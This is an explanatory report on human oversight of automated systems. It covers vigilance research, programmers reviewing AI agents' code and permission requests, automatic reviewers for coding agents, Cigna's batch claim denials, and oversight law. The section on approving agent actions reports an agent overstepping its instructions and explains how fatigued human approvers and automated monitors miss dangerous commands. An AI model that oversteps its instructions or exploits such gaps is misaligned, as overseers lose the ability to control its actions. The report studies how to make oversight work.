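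Someone whose mind has wandered reports nothing, so lapses of attention reduce both hits and false alarms and can look like reluctance to report. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes newer experiments that can separate lapses from the other causes. One found lower sensitivity, greater reluctance and more lapses, but later ones found only greater reluctance and more lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task.

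### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, however long they have been watching. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun in which people looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six. The larger disc appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows. When it appeared more often, people made more hits and more false alarms, as they would if they had become more willing to report it.

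In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used a task more like screening luggage. Observers searched cluttered pictures of overlapping objects for a tool, and each picture stayed on the screen until they answered.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

In a follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that the rarity of targets changed observers' criterion and not their sensitivity. Several attempts to improve the criterion failed. Brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and observers then kept the better criterion through a period of rare targets without feedback.

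Some of the misses may have been keypress errors. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) suggested that people who repeatedly answer "no" start to press the key before they have finished deciding. When observers could correct their previous answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that observers still frequently missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves.

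Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases on their own, without the other screening cases, they missed 12%. The six may have read more carefully because they were taking part in a study, but they were experts reading the same images.

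A stricter criterion for reporting errors can be rational when errors are rare. Suppose one output in 100 is wrong. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should report an error only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the reviewer should report an error as soon as the evidence favours one. An employer who wants reviewers to catch rare but serious errors therefore has to tolerate many false alarms and tell reviewers that they are acceptable.

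Reviewers may be less effective when an AI system is more accurate, because its errors are rarer. As a rough illustration, suppose Wolfe's miss rates applied to AI review. If 100 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, the reviewer would miss 16. If an improved system made only 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would miss 3. Fewer errors would get through, but the reviewer would read the same number of outputs to catch 7 errors instead of 84.

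### Automation that performs consistently

For *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had non-pilots work on a simplified flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They were supposed to notice and correct any malfunction the automation missed.

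Some participants used automation that handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, the share switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the variable system caught 82% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those with a constant system caught 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

The gap seems to have arisen because participants came to rely on a machine that behaved consistently. The rarity of failures does not explain it, because the variable system's average reliability was the same as the average of the two constant ones. Nor does time on watch, because both groups worked for the same length of time. In a second experiment, people whose only task was watching the gauges caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This supports the EDPS's proposal to give reviewers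 no other work while they are reviewing.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling people complacent for checking a dependable machine less often, because someone with several jobs to do may be right to do so. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would check the machine, and then show that people checked it less often. If Moray is right, some missed errors are the fault of whoever set the workload.

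### Threat image projection in airports

Real bombs are so rare in passengers' luggage that an airport screener may go a career without seeing one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who report the threat see a message that it was artificial, and those who clear the bag see a message that they missed one.

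*Sensory Alternation and Performance in a Vigilance Task* (Gruber, 1963) listed realistic artificial signals and feedback among the known remedies for the vigilance decrement. Threat image projection software, which came later, provides both and also gives supervisors a catch rate for each screener. The catch rate is useful only when it is based on a lot of data. If a screener finds 16 of 20 projected threats in a month, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

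It is hard to show that software that projects images of threats into bags helps screeners find real threats, because real threats are so rare. The best support is indirect and comes from Wolfe's finding that retraining with frequent targets and feedback improves the criterion people use for reporting a target. But an airport that projects a threat into one bag in 50 raises the frequency only to about 2%, which would still count as low in Wolfe's experiments. Screeners might also learn to recognise the software's images, and their scores would then overstate how well they find new threats.

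Artificial threats have been more clearly useful for studying vigilance at work. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, analysed four months of screeners' results. Screeners detected threats less reliably on longer shifts with many bags per minute, and on those busy shifts the decline appeared within the first ten minutes.

European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Daniela Buser and colleagues (2023) had 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to an hour. The share of threats they caught held steady when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, they inspected images faster and caught fewer threats as time went on. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. The results indicate that limiting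 how long reviewers work will not protect their catch rate if the queue moves too fast.

### How far the findings apply to AI review

A reader of an AI-written report can go back to a wrong figure because it stays on the page, whereas the skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a moment. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, a review of research on rest breaks, also separates self-paced concentration tasks from passive watching for rare targets.

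Self-paced work still tires people. That review describes concentration tasks as highly demanding, and Shalev gives the example of spelling mistakes, which are easy to spot in one sentence but harder to spot in a long text. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* cites a study in which detection declined even though participants could confirm or correct their responses.

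The rarity of errors is a more serious concern for document review than the classic vigilance decrement, because Wolfe's observers missed rare targets even when they could look at each picture for as long as they liked. Complacency also doesn't depend on a signal that disappears, and it is likely to carry over to such review, especially when reviewers have other work to do.

A person watching an AI agent work is in a position closer to that of Mackworth's participants. The agent's actions may scroll past quickly, and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered instruction. In 1979 Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. The 1995 analysis found losses in a wider range of tasks, but both give reason to expect sensitivity to decline when people watch fast-moving logs. Slowing the agent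 down, or showing the instruction beside each action, might help.

Some researchers doubt that the decrement matters much outside the laboratory. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and called the decrement "more presumed than established". For stationary signals he found a small loss, nearly all of which occurred within about 35 minutes. He also complained that most participants had little practice and that researchers rarely measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began. Peter Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, went further and argued that the decrement results largely from the tasks experimenters impose on people.

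Contrary to the sceptics, researchers have reported declines in sustained attention in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security-camera monitoring and baggage screening. Buser's results suggest that each side may be right about some workplaces, since screeners performed well for an hour until the workload became heavy.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker propose using signal detection theory to study the people who oversee AI. They separate conditions that affect a reviewer's ability to detect errors from those that affect the reviewer's willingness to report them. For example, an explanation of an output might help a reviewer detect errors, while a manager's annoyance at delays might make the reviewer less willing to report them.

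Researchers have applied signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but they can count hits and misses only after deciding which outputs are wrong. This is simple when the error is a false date, but to decide whether a job applicant was rejected unfairly, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A reviewer who uses a different standard will appear to miss errors and raise false alarms.

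## Programmers reviewing code written by AI agents

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project's code, shown line by line against the old version. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change and approves it, requests corrections or leaves comments, usually before the project adopts it.

A code reviewer who compares a change with a description of what the software should do is verifying it. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a website with a public record of reviews, so researchers can follow the same reviewers for months. The record does not show which approved changes contained errors.

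### Rising approval on GitHub

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used this record to study reviews of pull requests by five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. The reviews ran from January to July 2025. They concentrated on the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests, and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total.

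The study compared each reviewer's earlier reviews with the same person's later ones, so a rise in approvals could not simply reflect more lenient people starting to review. Approvals made up 30.1% of reviews in the first half of reviewers' histories and 36.8% in the second half. The difference was larger between the first and last tenths of the histories.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
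|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of inline comments per review, meaning remarks attached to a particular line of code, fell by 22%. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

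The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's histories to 13.5 hours in the second. This time includes waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't mean that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues think that the queues grew while the time spent reading shrank, but they did not measure reading time.

They conclude that the pattern best fits habituation, which would be a form of automation complacency.

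### The possibility that the agents improved

All four agents that Yu and colleagues analysed individually received updates during 2025. If the agents' code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The researchers had no measure of code quality and say they could not rule out this explanation, but they offer several pieces of indirect evidence, of varying strength, against it.

The first comparison is with 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, the approval rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about ten percentage points higher. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient towards everyone. But better agents would also have raised the approval rate for agents alone, so the comparison cannot separate habituation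 from improvement. It also uses monthly averages for the whole group, because only 26 reviewers had enough data to compare their individual approval rates over time.

Yu and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. Approval should depend on the date if the agents had improved, and on the number of reviews already done if reviewers had changed with practice. In a statistical model that included both, experience predicted approval and the date contributed little. This is better evidence for habituation, but the researchers fitted the model to each reviewer separately, and a person's review count always rises with the date. The two effects are hard to separate with a median of 17 reviews per person.

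The median pull request did not get smaller either, although a change of the same size can be easier to review if the code is cleaner. Among people who had reviewed pull requests from more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. Either a change in the reviewers or several agents improving at once could explain this.

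Yu and colleagues rely most on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate barely moved wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that people who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely people inspect code. Reviewers often comment to point out a problem, so they would write less about better code even if they read every line.

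Counting the bugs later found in approved code would be a much better test. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up published in September, but the dataset doesn't include that count.

The follow-up examines whether the wording of comments shows that a reviewer is paying less attention. It scored 10,104 inline comments for variety of vocabulary, density of information, technical detail and whether they requested an action. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but none of the four scores declined significantly, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words.

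A subtler method did find a change. The researchers used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far each person's later comments were from their earlier ones. The distance was greater than it would have been with the comments in random order. But different people's comments shifted in different directions, and starting work on another part of the project might also cause such a shift.

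The wording of comments is therefore a weak warning sign. Yu and colleagues expected comments to deteriorate before approval rates rose, but approval rates mostly changed first. They also trained a program to tell whether a batch of comments came from the later half of a person's history. When the program labeled a batch "later", it was right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing "later".

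### Reviewing code with planted defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, could count missed errors because they had planted them. Each of their 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks with the help of a coding agent. Participants read a task description and asked the agent to write the code. They could then read the code, edit it, test it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Before they submitted the code, it had to pass a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

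The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that passed the checks, and one with a failure that the checks reported. Participants saw their results after the first round.

One task was to calculate each member's balance from their charges and refunds. The code with the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who only reran the example supplied with the task might miss the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it because the balance would not be zero.

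Participants resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. The researchers also traced how far each attempt got.

| Silent-defect tasks in which the participant... | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
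| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognize it.

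Participants were much better at recognising a defect in the second round, although they did not check more often. By then they had practised and seen their results. One participant said failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Programmers at work may not find out which defects they missed, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary practice.

#### Confidence, thoroughness and time

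After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements. Of the 43 rated tasks in which they had missed a silent defect, they gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%). Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed after they saw their first-round results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. An employer would therefore learn very little from a reviewer's signed statement that they are confident in the code.

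Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. But people who tended to rate themselves highly had not generally spent longer or run more tests than people who tended to give themselves low ratings. A reviewer who feels less thorough than usual therefore has good reason to check again, but an employer cannot use these ratings to find the most careful reviewer.

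Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They must have spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing on the tasks where they resolved it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their visible activity could easily misjudge who reviews well.

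#### Skill and responsibility

Programmers with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Code reviewers, like monitoring pilots, seem to need skill in the work they are checking.

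People can use coding agents to produce code that they could not have written themselves. One participant accepted code after testing it, despite not understanding all of it. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that leaving the final approval to users is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible, because they may be accountable for a result they don't understand well enough to judge.

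#### The effect of a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, some people said an obvious mistake made them start checking again. One recalled that an AI system had cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it".

In the experiment, this alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, though, and one more success would have doubled the rate. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects that came before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). The researchers call the evidence for rapid fading "suggestive rather than conclusive".

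#### What the two studies can show

The experiment measured the catch rate under artificial conditions. The tasks were short, and one participant reported making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Two thirds of the solutions were faulty, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The rate also depended heavily on the choice of defect. Participants resolved 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a timetable task, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back.

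The GitHub study has the opposite strengths. Its reviewers were making decisions about real projects, and the researchers followed them for months instead of a single session. But nobody knew which pull requests were faulty, so the study shows how reviewers' behaviour changed, not whether they missed more errors. Reviewers might have left fewer comments because they were missing more errors or because the agent had improved.

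### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers often have to make decisions before there is finished code to review. A coding agent may ask permission to run a command, change a file or connect to the internet, and the user monitors it by allowing or refusing each request. The requests can come every few seconds, which encourages users to approve them reflexively. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation, also known as approval fatigue.

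According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do not approve everything they are shown.

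Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which resembles the vigilance decrement. The testers were professionals, but they were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users.

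Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeated the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn that software that learns from past approvals may treat approvals given out of fatigue as the user's preferences.

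An agent's requests for permission can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about coding agents and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but does not show what the script will do to the user's files. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking.

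#### Standing rules and automatic reviewers

Users can avoid some approval requests by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

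The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among the people who set them. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. In this group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, 133 of them because a participant had approved them.

Developers of coding agents have instead handed most approvals to a second AI system. In April 2026, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI described such a system for Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* and gave reviewer fatigue as one reason for it. In August, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

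Auto mode's software reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification cannot affect its decisions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The testers refused six of the 116 it let through, so adding a person who clicks through every request would have raised the combined catch rate by less than one percentage point. If the testers and the software had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

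Those testers are a low standard of comparison. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that the change would arguably be "a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Codex users now see very few approval requests. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have needed the user's approval under the old system. The automatic reviewer approves 713 of these and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of those, so only three reach the user. A person has time to read three requests properly, but will not see any dangerous action among the 713 approved automatically.

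## Human sign-off on automated decisions

Many laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, and legislators and judges have had to work out how much that person must do. A programmer can usually read an agent's command before approving it, but doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, reportedly signed off on denials of payment without opening the patient's file.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

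Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described it from company documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna had listed tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it would pay for each, and software compared incoming claims with the list. According to Cigna, the system automatically approved claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Claims that did not match went to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signed the denials electronically in batches.

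Cigna's doctors could deny health insurance claims in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, including 121,000 by one doctor, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. According to a later ProPublica report, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request to approve expensive care in advance. Some doctors complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes. Even at that pace, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, enough to occupy about 60 full-time doctors for the two months.

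The savings depended on quick reviews. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that small claims had cost more to review than to pay. In 2014 Cigna considered using the system for a nerve test it had been paying for without review. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Fully reviewing every claim could therefore have cost more than it saved.

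Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx sped up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because reviews took place after treatment. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it also disputed the 1.2-second figure and said doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In another filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

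Even on this account, the doctors largely repeated the software's comparison. The code and the policy can show whether the software applied Cigna's list correctly. To find out whether the list was wrong for a particular patient, a doctor would need the medical record or an explanation from whoever ordered the test.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

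In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person can change the result. A route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver step by step. Batch sign-off resembles the single-route case. Chiodo and colleagues argue that such a passive role makes people especially prone to automation bias and fatigue, and that they may lack the courage to stop the process.

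### The lawsuit and California's new rule

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director but that the software, PxDx, decided instead. Cigna replied that doctors operated PxDx and were therefore making the decisions.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the policyholders alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

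At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so he made no finding about how the doctors actually worked. He ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their bills. All six lost their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment.

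The parties to the case were still gathering evidence in August 2026. One of the three plaintiffs withdrew that month under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In it, the parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs could represent a wider class of policyholders. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

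The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) prohibits a health plan's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent, licensed clinician must make that decision by considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, clinical history. The law covers reviews before and after treatment. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

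Unlike many review duties, SB 1120 specifies evidence the reviewer must consider that the software did not produce. A doctor who looked only at a code and a coverage policy would struggle to comply. Health plans must also let regulators inspect the software and must periodically review its performance. When they deny a request, they must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. But the law sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum caseload, so an inspector will need other evidence to tell whether a doctor really considered the patient's history.

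### How European law tries to exclude empty review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit, if it is "based solely on automated processing", meaning that no human takes a real part in it. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

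The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could hire somebody just to click "approve". Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines finalised in 2018, which require meaningful oversight by somebody who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The UK regulator applied much the same test to the hiring manager who glanced at red-rated candidates before rejecting them.

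In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

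The Court was concerned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would probably not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. After the ruling, a bank employee's signature does not necessarily take a credit score outside Article 22. The judgment sets no percentage of refusals at which reliance becomes "strong", so courts will have to decide that case by case.

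The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in more circumstances, provided they inform people, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so an empty review does not count.

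Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give overseers the means to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak safeguard, because people can know about a bias and still show it. Its rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match is more concrete.

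The amendment that postponed Article 14 took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Garrigues gives separate dates for stand-alone systems and AI inside regulated products.

| Rule on human review | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force since May 2018 |
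| California's SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 |
| The UK's revised rules on automated decisions | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14: stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14: high-risk AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

A European bank that uses AI to score borrowers has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR now, but has another year before Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies.

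### Green's case against oversight policies

Laws of this kind rest on the assumption that a competent person with enough authority will catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion to override an algorithm, and some were meant to make human involvement meaningful through training or explanations.

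Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require. They tend to defer to automated advice and are poor at judging whether a particular prediction is accurate. When they override an algorithm, they often replace good predictions with worse ones or introduce biases of their own. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning do not reliably solve the problem and can make people more willing to accept bad advice.

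If reviewers cannot tell good output from bad, a human-oversight policy may be worse than useless, because it makes a flawed system easier to adopt. Green discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The court relied partly on judges' ability to use the scores cautiously and exercise discretion. But a judge who cannot tell a good score from a bad one cannot offer much protection, and the promise of discretion still helps to justify using the tool.

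The policies also let the algorithm's vendor and the agency that bought it shift blame for harm to the official who made the final decision, even if that official had little chance of preventing the error.

Green proposes that before deploying an algorithm, an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide empirical evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Green wrote about governments, but an insurer could also test its oversight before introducing batch sign-off, by mixing wrongly flagged claims into a trial batch and counting how many its doctors catch.

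### Whether reviewers correct unfair recommendations

Experiments published since Green's article support his doubts about unfair recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations, across 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and all four had CVs of comparable quality. The fifth was unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union.

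Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be influenced by them. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes.

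Those participants were recruited online and had no real vacancy to fill, and professionals might do better. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) tested about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany and made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow the advice when the system discriminated as when it was fair.

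Checking facts would not have helped much in the hiring experiment, because the CVs of the candidates the AI passed over contained no errors to catch. A preference for one group is also easier to see across hundreds of shortlists than in a single one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of individual outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which somebody examines aggregate results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned. An employer worried about discrimination needs systemic oversight even if every hiring manager reads each CV carefully.

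### The case for keeping a human reviewer

Reviewers have done better in some real workplaces. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow recommendations based on those scores.

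In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of workers' decisions. The workers selected Black and white children's cases for investigation at rates that differed by 9%. The difference would have been 20% if they had simply followed the algorithm.

The hotline staff had a reason to disagree with a particular score because they knew what the caller had told them, which was not factored into the score. A doctor who sees only the code and the policy has little basis for disagreeing. The hotline results therefore show what evidence for a working oversight arrangement might look like, more than they refute Green.

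People may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe several roles people can play, including justifying a decision and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. For example, a rejected applicant may want someone to hear an explanation that does not fit any box on the form.

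Appeals suit human reviewers well. The person appealing identifies the decision that may be wrong and can supply new evidence, so the reviewer does not have to search thousands of decisions for a rare mistake. Cigna says its doctors would overturn a PxDx denial if an appeal showed that the test was necessary. Van Terheyden lost his appeal before Cigna's own doctor but won before an outside reviewer, which suggests that appeals should go to somebody independent.

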